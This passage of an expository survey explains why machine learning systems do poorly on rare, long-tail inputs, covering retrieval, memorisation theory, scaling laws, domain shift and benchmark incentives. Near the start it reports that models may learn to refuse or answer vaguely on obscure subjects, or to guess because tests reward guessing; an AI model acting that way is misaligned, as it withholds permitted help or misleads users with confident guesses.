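After pretraining, developers adjust a model using human ratings of its answers. Badhe and colleagues say that the examples used in this stage are mostly about common subjects, and that the model may learn to give vague answers or refuse when asked about obscure ones. Tests that reward guessing have the opposite effect. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the developer scores an honest "I don't know" during this stage.

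The last step is choosing each token. Many systems first discard the least likely candidates, and the survey argues that this can remove a correct but rare answer. Suppose a model gives three wrong names probabilities of 60%, 25% and 12%, and the right name 3%. A common method keeps candidates in order of likelihood until their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 95%. Here it would keep the three wrong names and drop the right one.

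If a model would give the right name only 3% of the time without a sampling cut-off, discarding that name lowers its accuracy only slightly. Kandpal and colleagues had their models always pick the most likely token, so their models' errors came from ranking a wrong answer first. The cut-off may matter more for long or creative text than for factual questions.

### Languages with little text

Ordinary questions can become tail inputs when they are written in a language with little text on the web. Badhe and colleagues report severe drops in performance in Amharic, spoken in Ethiopia, and Sepedi, spoken in South Africa. Models have less text to learn from in these languages, and tokenisers designed around English split the words into many pieces. The complex word structure of both languages makes the splitting worse.

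The survey also cites work in which models followed instructions less well and were more likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages. A safety test only in English would miss both problems.

A widely spoken language can include dialects and ways of writing that are rare in training data. According to the survey, models often failed on reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they could solve in standard English. They also did worse on messages in Indian languages typed in Latin letters, even when they seemed to understand what the user wanted. Typing this way is common, though it is rare in the training data. The survey also reports that models were highly accurate on cultural questions about the United States but much less accurate on those about Ethiopia asked in Amharic. Because both the language and the subject differed, it is unclear how much each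 contributed to the gap.

### Looking the fact up

A model does not need to store a rare fact if it can look the fact up when asked. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for text related to the question and adds what it finds to the model's input. One relevant document may be enough for the model to answer correctly, even if it would have needed thousands during training to learn the fact.

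Kandpal and colleagues tested the best case for search by giving models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. The models became much more accurate, and they did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people also had. So the main difficulty with these questions was remembering the answer. Ordinary keyword search also helped with both common and rare facts, especially rare ones, although it was slightly less likely to find the right passage for them.

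Mallen and colleagues looked more closely at what happens when a search fails. For each PopQA question, a search program gave GPT-3 one paragraph from Wikipedia:

| GPT-3's answer | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without search | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with search | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without search | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

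Search raised GPT-3's accuracy from 34% to 41%. It found a paragraph containing the answer for only 42% of questions, and on those GPT-3 was right about 84% of the time. On the rest, GPT-3 was right about 10% of the time, compared with 22% when it was given no paragraph. The irrelevant text made it miss questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

Since GPT-3 could already answer many questions about popular subjects, the researchers tried searching only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold. Combined with a method in which the model generates its own background passage, this raised accuracy to 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than any method that treated all questions alike. Search also helped a model with 2.7 billion parameters beat the larger GPT-3, which had no search program, on the 4,000 least popular subjects.

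These figures come from a system that read one paragraph from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A current assistant can search the live web several times and compare pages, so it should fail less often, but it still cannot find a local court rule that nobody has put online. Badhe and colleagues add that search programs may themselves favour documents about common subjects, and that a change in what a search engine indexes or allows can suddenly remove a source. If the search finds nothing, the scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues criticise still reward a guess.

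Search also helps less when the model has the facts but cannot combine them. In MIMIC-RD, a test described in the survey, open-source models had to identify patients' rare diseases. They missed about 60% even when the prompt included the relevant signs and symptoms. A search might have found a description of each disease, but the model would first have had to suspect the disease or recognise which symptoms belonged together.

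## Why rare kinds of input cost so much data

Rule learners, image classifiers and language models work in very different ways, but they all needed large amounts of extra data to make small gains on rare kinds of input. Several theoretical results help explain why. Some apply to any learner, and others only to neural networks trained in the usual way.

### The cost of getting a singleton wrong

Deep networks usually fit the oddities in their training data, and Feldman asked whether they need to. His basic model has N kinds of input, each with one correct label. The learner may know how many common and rare kinds to expect, but not which kinds are which. For many kinds, it can't work out the label from other kinds, so it has to see an example of each.

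He proved that for a learner with n training examples,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

The lowest achievable error is that of the best possible learner with the same amount of data. The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. The chance that this kind appears exactly once in n training examples (a singleton) is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the formula weights each frequency by that chance. A model that gets a singleton wrong will get that kind wrong whenever it comes up again, which adds τ₁ to the error rate on average.

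Feldman works this out for 50,000 samples from a Zipf distribution with 50,000 kinds. About 17% of the samples, or 8,500, are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. In other words, a kind seen once would appear 0.47 times, on average, in a second sample of the same size. (The Good-Turing adjusted count estimates the same quantity, and it was also close to 0.47 for Koehn's word pairs.)

The 8,500 singletons therefore represent about 8% of future inputs. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on these inputs gets a tenth of them right, so it loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Even the best learner is wrong on about 15% of new inputs, because about 17% are of kinds missing from the sample and it can only guess on those. Ignoring the singletons raises the error rate from about 15% to about 22%.

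### Useful and worthless singletons

Memorising only the singletons that will come up again would be more efficient, but the learner can't tell which those are. Another of Feldman's examples shows why. When n is 1,000, half of all inputs come from 500 kinds that each make up one input in 1,000, and the other half come from 500,000 kinds that each make up one in a million.

A sample of 1,000 will contain about 184 singletons from the more common group and 500 from the rarer one. A memorised label from the more common group will help with one future input in 1,000, while one from the rarer group will almost never help. Because all 684 have appeared exactly once, the learner can't use their counts to tell the two groups apart. To get the 184 useful labels, it has to memorise the other 500 as well. If it memorises none of them, it loses reliable answers on about 18% of future inputs.

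The same reasoning covers wrong labels. If the label on a singleton is more likely to be right than any other label, fitting it is still best, though the benefit is smaller. If the given label has an 80% chance of being right and the next most likely has 15%, not fitting the example raises the expected error by at least 65% of τ₁. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a review of research on memorisation, conclude that training cannot statistically distinguish mislabelled examples from useful examples of rare subpopulations. Danyluk and Provost had run into this problem in their telephone data thirty years earlier.

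The theorem applies only to what the learner can infer from the training set. A second person checking the labels could still catch some of the mistakes.

The result also depends on many kinds having frequencies around 1/n, where n is the sample size. If every rare kind were so rare that it almost never came up twice, many kinds could appear only once in the dataset, but ignoring them would barely increase the error. In a long-tailed distribution, some kinds have frequencies around 1/n over a wide range of sample sizes, so a larger dataset contains new kinds that appear only once.

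Evidence from real networks supports the theory. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model gets the example right when trained with it but would probably get it wrong when trained without it. He and Chiyuan Zhang later found such examples in ImageNet and other image collections, and removing them from the training data significantly lowered accuracy. They also found pairs of unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image lowered accuracy on the test image but hardly affected other images.

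Privacy research provides less direct evidence. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect the model, so the model can't memorise individual labels. In one study that Feldman cites, this reduced accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. Private training also adds random noise, so the lack of memorisation may not explain the whole loss. But the images that private models get wrong and ordinary models get right tend to be atypical or outliers.

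### When training stops

Feldman's theorem does not describe how a network learns a rare kind. Developers usually train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. They stop training when further changes make little difference to the average loss.

Training can stop before a model has finished learning the rare kinds of input, according to *Learning Statistical Models Which Predict Well Across Many Rare Categories* (2023), a set of informal notes. Suppose training stops when the slope of the average loss is below 0.001 for every parameter, and that one parameter affects only a single kind of input. If that kind makes up a tenth of the data, the slope of the loss on that kind must be below 0.01. If it makes up one ten-thousandth, the slope can be almost 10, so the parameter may still be far from its best value.

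When different kinds of input share parameters, improving the model on one kind can also make it worse on another. For example, consider a dataset in which a majority group makes up seven eighths of the data and a minority group makes up the rest. At the point where the average loss is lowest, a small change to the parameters could lower the minority's loss by seven units while raising the majority's by one. Training on average loss will not make that change, because the two effects cancel out in the average. A large network may have enough parameters to avoid most of these trade-offs.

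### Noise from common examples

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, argue that common examples can also drown out rare ones during training. They run Mobileye, which sells an alternative to purely end-to-end driving systems, in which one network learns to drive from recordings of human drivers. They therefore have a commercial interest in their conclusion that such systems will improve very slowly with more data. The article also links to Mobileye's own workaround.

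The argument uses an artificial dataset. Nine tenths of the examples belong to one common kind with two labels, each correct half the time. This kind represents ordinary moments on the road when a driver could safely do either of two things. The other tenth is made up of many rare kinds, each with a single fixed label, whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. A network with one hidden layer learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after every example.

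Whether the network labels a particular rare kind of input correctly depends mostly on one number inside the network. A kind with frequency p appears about pT times in T steps. Its label is always the same, so each appearance pushes the number in the same direction, and the total push, or signal, grows in proportion to pT.

The common examples also push on this number. Their labels are effectively coin flips, so their pushes go both ways and partly cancel, and the total grows only as √T. If the inputs have d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each push acts on any one number, so the noise is about √(T/d). This gives

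signal / noise = pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network can learn the rare kind reliably only when this ratio is at least about 1, which requires

T ≥ 1/(d p²), approximately

A kind that is half as common therefore needs four times as many steps. With d = 1,000, the formula gives:

| Frequency of the kind | Steps needed | Appearances by then | Samples per appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
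| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 million |

### Does the limit apply to every learner?

A program that stores the label of each kind of input in a table would do much better on this dataset. The rare inputs repeat exactly and their labels never vary, so the table needs only one example of each, which takes about 1/p samples. It stores the coin flips under the common kind, where they cannot affect the other entries. The 1/p² requirement therefore comes from a training method in which every example changes shared parameters. The lookup table beats this limit, so the limit does not fit Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's description of it as "information-theoretic", which would mean that no learner could beat it.

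Ambiguous labels on rare kinds of input raise the number of samples needed, but that number still grows as 1/p, not 1/p², where p is the probability that a given kind appears. Suppose drivers in a rare situation choose one action 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Finding out which is more common, with 95% reliability, takes about 65 appearances of the situation, or about 65/p samples.

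A lookup table could not drive a car, since no two road scenes are identical. A neural network can apply what it learned from one scene to similar ones because its examples share parameters, but this sharing also lets the noise spread between examples. This is a plausible drawback of training networks this way, but the argument does not show that it is unavoidable.

The formula also matters only for kinds rarer than 1/d. If d is 1,000 and a kind makes up 1% of the data, the formula gives 10 steps, but the kind takes about 100 steps to appear once. If d were a million, the same problem would arise for any kind more common than one in a million. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua estimate orders of magnitude and report no experiments. They conjecture that rare kinds are even harder to learn in networks with many layers.

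### The scaling exponent

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also cite the "Chinchilla law" for language models. It is a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's loss falls as data, parameters or computation grow. They say that under this law, error falls as T^(−α), where T is the amount of data and α is below 0.1. If α is 0.1, reducing the error a hundredfold takes 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as much data.

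That exponent fits an earlier law better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power of model size, of dataset size and of computation, with exponents of about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data.

The Chinchilla law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a different formula:

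L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text can't be predicted with certainty. The usual figure for the data exponent β is about 0.28, so reducing the loss caused by limited data a hundredfold takes about 14 million times as much data. That is still impractical, but far less than 10²⁰ times.

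Much of the difference between the two exponents can come from E. Suppose E is 1.7, and twelve times as much data lowers the loss from 2.7 to 2.2. The whole loss falls by 19%, an exponent of 0.08, while the avoidable part, the loss above E, falls by half, from 1.0 to 0.5, an exponent of 0.28. The exponent for the avoidable part is the right one to use in arguing about how fast errors approach zero.

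No published exponent justifies extrapolating this far. The models behind the Chinchilla fit trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, a hundredfold range, according to the replication attempt *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions became less accurate as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the predicted ones grew. The formula also describes how well a model predicts text, and a driving system's error rate may fall faster or more slowly.

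### How a Zipf distribution produces a scaling law

A long tail can make progress slow even without any noise. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a learner that is just a lookup table. It recalls the label of every kind it has seen and makes an error on every kind it hasn't. If kind i has frequency θᵢ, the expected error after n examples is

Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

This is the same sum that the Good-Turing formula estimates.

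Now suppose the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, with θᵢ proportional to 1/i^(1+a) for some a above zero. After n examples, the table has probably seen the kinds with frequencies above about 1/n, which are those up to a rank of about n^(1/(1+a)). The kinds beyond rank i together hold a share of probability proportional to 1/i^a. Putting the two together gives

error ∝ n^(−a/(1+a))

The error follows a scaling law whose exponent depends only on the shape of the tail. If a is 1, a hundred times as much data lets the table cover ten times as many kinds and cuts the error to a tenth. If a is 0.1, the tail is much heavier and the exponent is 1/11, so halving the error takes 2¹¹, or 2,048, times as much data.

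The same learner improves very quickly when there is no tail. With 1,000 equally common kinds of input, its error is about 0.7% after 5,000 examples and about 0.005% after 10,000.

Hutter's formula can be compared with the one that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derived for stochastic gradient descent on the same distributions:

| Frequency of the kind ranked i | Lookup table: exponent | Data for a hundredfold cut in error | Gradient descent: exponent | Data for a hundredfold cut in error |
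|---|---|---|---|---|
| proportional to 1/i² | 0.5 | 10⁴ times | 0.25 | 10⁸ times |
| proportional to 1/i^1.25 | 0.2 | 10¹⁰ times | 0.1 | 10²⁰ times |

The noise argument halves the exponent, but the long tail alone already requires an enormous amount of data. Hutter also gave his learner noisy labels. For squared loss, the noise added a term that shrinks as 1/n and left the Zipf exponent unchanged. Halving the exponent therefore requires not only noisy labels and a long tail but also a training method that lets noise from common examples affect what the model has learned about rare ones.

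Hutter admits that a lookup table is an unrealistic model of deep learning. Unlike real networks, his table doesn't generalise to inputs it has never seen. He also tried the model on the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the distinct words appeared only once. The error followed a power law fairly well at first, then fell faster, because any finite text has a rarest word.

### From kinds of input to skills

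*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from memorised labels to skills, such as continuing a numbered list or adding two numbers. It assumes that a network either has a skill or doesn't, that it needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn one, and that the frequencies at which text requires different skills follow a Zipf distribution. The data exponent is then a/(1+a), as in Hutter's model.

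They tested this on an artificial dataset with 500 tasks, each of which involved determining whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common, and usually went from failing a task to solving it within a narrow range of data. The average loss still fell smoothly because it combined hundreds of these jumps. If real models learn this way, a steady improvement in the average gives little indication of when a model will acquire a particular rare skill.

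The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, loss fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083. If the theory is right, the frequency of the i-th most common skill should be proportional to 1/i^1.083. Michaud and colleagues tried to identify skills by sorting 10,000 word predictions into groups that would change the smallest model's parameters in similar ways. Group size fell with rank as 1/i^1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the exponent. That is compatible with the theory, but also with many others. Most predictions also improved gradually instead of in one jump.

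The theory also predicts a data exponent smaller than the parameter exponent. Kaplan and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.076, for which the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095.

Properties of language other than its Zipf distribution may explain its scaling laws better. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts scaling exponents from measurements of how quickly the correlation between two tokens in a text collection fades with the distance between them, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The predictions closely matched the exponents of models trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. A Zipf distribution is enough to produce a scaling law, but researchers have not shown that it is the main cause of the ones observed in language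 models.

### New inputs require assumptions

More data eventually helps with a rare kind of input because examples of it appear. But if the training data comes from the wrong setting, examples may never appear. The data then fits more than one answer, as with the foggy photographs, and doesn't determine which is right.

In practice, developers hope that the old and new settings are related. They may also have unlabelled inputs from the new setting, such as photographs from a new camera that nobody has sorted yet. Three conditions might make learning possible:

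- The correct label for any given input is the same in both settings.
- The inputs in the two settings look alike to the models that the learner can choose from.
- At least one of those models works well in both settings.

In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues proved that the condition about labels is not enough, even with one of the other two conditions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents their theorems.

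A small example shows what happens when no available model works in both settings. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and each model picks a cut-off, giving one label to numbers above it and another to numbers below. The training data has only even numbers, and the new setting has only odd ones. Nearly the same share of each lies above any cut-off, so no cut-off separates the two settings. If the correct label is A for even numbers and B for odd ones, every training example has label A. A learner that picks the obvious model, which labels everything A, will be wrong on every input in the new setting.

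A different problem arises when one model could handle both the training inputs and the new ones, but the new ones look different. Suppose a developer trains an animal classifier on daytime photographs and wants to use it at night. Some network may classify both day and night photographs correctly, but many networks that give the same labels to the daytime photographs will give different labels to the night ones. The developer can learn from unlabelled night photographs what the inputs look like, but not which of those networks labels them correctly.

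These theorems describe worst cases, and in practice the new setting is usually more closely related to the old one. CLIP recognised some drawings after training only on photographs, because drawings keep many of the shapes of real objects. The theorems imply that such success always depends on an assumption about how the new inputs resemble the old ones, so no amount of data from the old setting can guarantee it for arbitrary new inputs.

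### Combining rare parts

One useful assumption is that new inputs are combinations of familiar parts. A thousand parts can form 499,500 pairs, far too many to collect examples of each. If a model can learn the parts separately and combine them correctly, it needs examples of only the thousand parts.

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, proved that a model can handle a new combination of rare parts even when each part has appeared only once. Their theorem covers a linear model, in which each part adds a fixed amount to the answer, as items do on a restaurant bill. Suppose you know from many bills that coffee costs $3. One bill for coffee and truffles comes to $23, and another for coffee and caviar comes to $53. Truffles therefore cost $20 and caviar $50, so you can predict a $70 bill for truffles and caviar, although nobody has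 ordered them together.

The model can learn rare parts because most training examples contain at most one, so it can subtract the effect of the common parts and attribute the rest to the rare one. If the answers contain random noise with variance σ², the estimate for a rare part that appeared once has an expected squared error of roughly σ². The prediction for a combination of t such parts then has an expected squared error of about tσ², up to a logarithmic factor.

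Zhou and colleagues also trained neural networks to add up the numbers represented by three pictures. Most of the pictures were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from other alphabets, to which the researchers had assigned values from 0 to 9. Each of these ten pictures appeared exactly once in training. Every test example contained two of them, a combination that the networks had never seen:

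| How the network processes the pictures | Test loss after memorising the training data | Test loss with a strong penalty on large weights |
|---|---|---|
| Each separately, then adds the results | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Each separately, then combines them with a small network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| All three together from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The penalty kept the networks from fully memorising the training data. It raised the training loss only slightly but made the separate-picture networks much worse at the new combinations. This supports Feldman's view that memorising rare examples is useful, and suggests that the benefit can extend beyond inputs similar to the memorised ones.

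Memorisation alone was not enough. The network that mixed the pictures from the start also fitted its training data almost perfectly, but it failed on the new combinations. The researchers had built part of the solution into the successful networks by keeping the pictures separate. The test also reused the same ten pictures, so it did not measure whether a network could recognise a new drawing of a character it had seen once. In another experiment, with ordinary digits, the networks that kept the pictures separate did handle new images of a rare digit in new combinations.

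Adding numbers is an unusually easy way to combine parts, because each part contributes the same amount whatever appears beside it. In road scenes, what one part means often depends on the others. A self-driving car may have learned about stop signs and about shirts, but adding the two together would not lead it to ignore a stop sign printed on a shirt.

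## How research habits and incentives affected progress

The theory explains why rare kinds of input need so much data, but researchers' habits in choosing what to measure and which problems to work on may also have affected progress. There is good evidence that these habits existed. Showing that they slowed progress is much harder, because nobody can rerun thirty years of research with different habits.

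### What leaderboards reward

A leaderboard usually ranks models by their average score on a shared test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" in machine learning, under which the case for a new method depends largely on whether it beats the best existing score.

Suppose rare kinds of input make up 1% of a test set, and a new method cuts the error rate on them from 60% to 30%. The overall score rises by 0.3 points. Another method could gain the same 0.3 points by lowering the error rate on all the other inputs from 5% to 4.7%. On a test of 10,000 images, the random error in each score is about 0.45 points, so anyone comparing only the two scores could mistake either gain for luck.

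Directly measuring a model's accuracy on rare inputs takes a lot of data. If one kind of input appears once in every 100,000 samples, it takes about ten million random samples to collect a hundred examples, and even a hundred give only a rough estimate. If the model gets 80 of them right, its true accuracy on that kind of input could be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. MMLU, a popular test of language models, has 14,042 questions. A random sample of that size would have only a 13% chance of including even one such input.

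The same ten million samples would also cover every other kind of input that is equally rare, which spreads the cost. But the labels would have to be extraordinarily accurate. If labellers mistakenly give the rare label to one common image in 100,000, about half of the images with that label will be wrong. A developer who suspects a weakness can seek out a hundred examples, which is far cheaper but does not reveal weaknesses that nobody suspects.

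Badhe and colleagues argue that popular tests of language models favour common knowledge because their questions often come from standardised exams or Wikipedia trivia. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, which tests general legal reasoning, but audits found that such models often invented citations when asked about obscure local jurisdictions.

Developers may not notice these failures after release either. Murphy and Underwood's *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* cites a 2024 survey in which half of the responding machine learning practitioners said they did not monitor their models' performance in use.

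### The case for benchmarks

Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks but argues that benchmarks worked anyway. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. Although so much research relies on so little data, popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet.

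In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether networks keep their ImageNet ranking on other data. They built a dataset as large as ImageNet but as different from it as they could manage, then trained the main ImageNet-era networks on it from scratch. The ranking stayed the same, although accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets.

So competition over average scores identified better image classifiers. But the ImageNot ranking also uses average scores, and two networks can rank in the same order on both datasets while failing on different rare inputs. Hardt adds that rankings are less stable on benchmarks that combine many tasks, as tests of language models often do. On such benchmarks, adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the best ones.

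One proposed remedy is to keep updating a benchmark with examples that the current models get wrong. This should draw attention to the tail, but Hardt's group proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

If reliance on average scores were the main obstacle, progress should have been faster on tests that weight rare and common classes equally. Results on those tests are mixed. Scores rose on ImageNet-LT but hardly moved on iNaturalist. Better measurement helps researchers find where a model fails, but they still need a way to fix those failures.

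### Adversarial examples: a narrowed problem

Research on adversarial examples has concentrated on one simplified version of the problem. Someone trying to fool an image classifier could alter a picture in any number of ways, so researchers set a limit to make the problem manageable. In the usual CIFAR-10 version, each colour value of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. Changes this small usually leave the picture recognisable to a person but can make a classifier mislabel it.

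The main defence is adversarial training. It replaces the loss on each training image with the highest loss that any permitted change δ could cause:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The model learns from the worst permitted version of each image. Finding those versions is slow. With common settings, a training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

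Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on unaltered images. Papers seldom say by how much, because they rarely report the accuracy of the same network without the defence. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated the difference for models on RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with a standard set of attacks:

| Dataset | Models | Average accuracy on unaltered images | Average accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost relative to similar undefended networks |
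|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The ImageNet models faced changes half as large. Many of the CIFAR comparisons use a related network because no accuracy figure was available for the exact one. The losses are 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100 when only exact matches are included. These are also averages, so they do not show whether the lost accuracy came mostly from common or unusual images.

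Progress on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has been slow. The best score under attack was about 71% in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 74% in 2024. The highest score in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison is 75.3%, from a model that gets 93.6% of unaltered images right. None of the CIFAR-10 models in that category is from after 2024. Either nobody has found a better method, or fewer people are trying.

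Much of the earlier improvement came from more training data. Wu, Song and colleagues argue in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* that progress had stalled until researchers added images produced by generative models. In one of their experiments, a network scored 57% under a somewhat easier attack when trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images, and 74% when nine tenths of the training images were generated.

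Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the limits of this approach. Their best model used 300 million generated images and over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They predicted that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful chips then available, and that accuracy would level off near 90% however much computation was used. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% because some of the alterations had changed what the tiny picture appeared to show, so part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself.

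Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that simplified problems help drive progress, but warned against focusing too heavily on any one of them. One such problem is robustness to small changes in an input. Real adversaries can make larger changes. Someone trying to get a copied picture past a copyright filter can alter it visibly, as long as the picture is still worth copying. Robustness to small changes is also a poor guide to how a system will handle many rare natural inputs. For example, it does not address a stop sign printed on a shirt, which the classifier may recognise perfectly well.

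Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Position*. They consider the image problem largely unsolved, even though it had a clear definition of success, a fixed limit on the attacker and a simple score, and they say that many tests of defences still lack rigour. They argue that researchers lost these advantages when they moved on to general-purpose models, which made the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. They also report the opposing view that the new problems look harder because researchers have finally stopped studying toy versions.

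Hendrycks and colleagues want broader definitions of robustness, while Rando and colleagues think scientific work should concentrate on narrow, well-defined problems, because if those can't be solved, there is little hope for the rest. The narrowing of research is well documented, but slow progress on such a precisely defined task suggests that the difficulty of the problem mattered at least as much as the choice to focus on it.

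### Different names and different tests

Researchers working on tail inputs have often belonged to separate communities, each with its own vocabulary and way of keeping score:

| Community | Common name for the problem | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rule learning | small disjuncts | error rate by rule size |
| Language modelling | data sparsity | cross-entropy |
| Image recognition | long-tailed recognition | average of per-class accuracies |
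| Medical imaging | hidden stratification | AUC within each subgroup |
| Self-driving cars | edge cases | crashes per million miles |

Researchers cannot convert a gain in one of these measures into a gain in another. Badhe and colleagues describe the same split within research on language models. Studies of memorisation appear mostly at machine learning and systems conferences, work on who is under-represented appears in ethics and fairness research, and methods such as retrieval appear at language-processing conferences. They say differences in terms, benchmarks and test procedures make findings hard to compare, and that the field still lacks a stable definition of rare knowledge. A fact that is rare on the web, for example, may be basic knowledge in materials science.

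This fragmentation probably wasted some effort. Researchers working on rule learning in the 1990s and users of SMOTE years later both overstated their gains by choosing settings on the test data, and DomainBed found that researchers in domain generalisation had been comparing methods tuned in different ways. But some separation was reasonable, because a rare class, a new camera and a hostile user need different remedies. Badhe and colleagues document the fragmentation but don't measure how much it delayed research.

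### The return on common inputs

Companies have a financial reason to work on common inputs first. Suppose a service answers a million queries a day. One kind of query makes up 1% of them, another arrives once a day, and fixing the model's answers to either would cost $1,000. Over a year, the first fix would cost about 0.03 cents per improved answer, and the second would cost $2.74 per improved answer.

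Casado and Bornstein (2020) wrote *Taming the Tail* for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and based it on conversations with dozens of machine learning teams. They argue that companies in long-tailed markets can face diseconomies of scale because the benefit of extra data falls faster than its cost. At some point, they say, a developer may need ten times as much data for a result that seems twice as good. This estimate is anecdotal and relies on a subjective judgment of quality.

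Some advice on handling rare inputs is to keep them away from the model. A company can restrict what users enter, or pass exceptional cases to a person. LinkedIn supposedly had 17,000 different entries related to IBM before it began suggesting completions as people typed. The suggestions made the software's task easier without improving its ability to interpret unusual entries.

The essay also describes companies that worked on the tail directly. Tesla assembled a large collection of odd stop signs. Engineers at Cloudflare, which protects websites, found hundreds of types of automated visitors, sorted them into six or seven categories and trained a separate model for each category. The essay dates from a time when, by its own account, relatively few companies relied heavily on large pretrained models. General models that serve many customers have probably reduced the separate work each customer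 needs.

Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that companies have incentives to make systems partly robust but little incentive to prepare for events outside their experience. The incentive depends on how much a company itself loses when its system fails. A company may lose little when its chatbot gets an obscure question wrong, but a robotaxi company can lose its permits over one collision, so it has a strong commercial reason to work on rare events. None of this shows how companies divided their research budgets, so the commercial explanation is plausible but largely untested.

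### *The Bitter Lesson*

Many researchers also doubted that special methods for rare inputs were worth developing. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, explained the reasoning behind such doubts in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that could use growing amounts of computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a particular problem. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers made quick gains by building in what they knew, but their systems were later overtaken by ones that relied on large-scale search or learning.

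A researcher who accepts this has good reason not to spend three years on a better method for rare classes, since a larger model may make it obsolete. There were already examples in work on rare inputs. Stupid Backoff approached the quality of much more careful smoothing once it had enough text, and CLIP's varied training images improved accuracy in new settings more than years of specialised training methods had.

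The preference for scale is older than Sutton's essay, since Google's Stupid Backoff dates from 2007. The essay is therefore better evidence of what many researchers had come to believe than of why they believed it. Murphy and Underwood credit deep learning and "sheer scale" with solving old problems that had seemed intractable. Their impression, which is not based on a survey, is that a generation of computer scientists has given up introspection to enjoy the success of computation.

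Sutton's argument relies on computation becoming cheaper, and recordings of rare events do not become cheaper in the same way. A larger model can make better use of related examples, but faster chips cannot supply footage of a flooded road at night if no camera has filmed one. On CIFAR-10, more computation and generated data raised the scores, but Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that meaningful further progress would require better algorithms and network designs.

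### A tail that moves

The preference for scale did bring progress on tail inputs. Larger models trained on more data now handle many inputs that earlier systems could not. The tail can still look the same size, because people use each better system for more things, which brings new rare inputs.

Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses and people use it 10,000 times a day, so it fails 10 times a day. A new version is 100 times as reliable, failing once in 100,000 uses. If people then trust it with more work and use it 10 million times a day, it fails 100 times a day.

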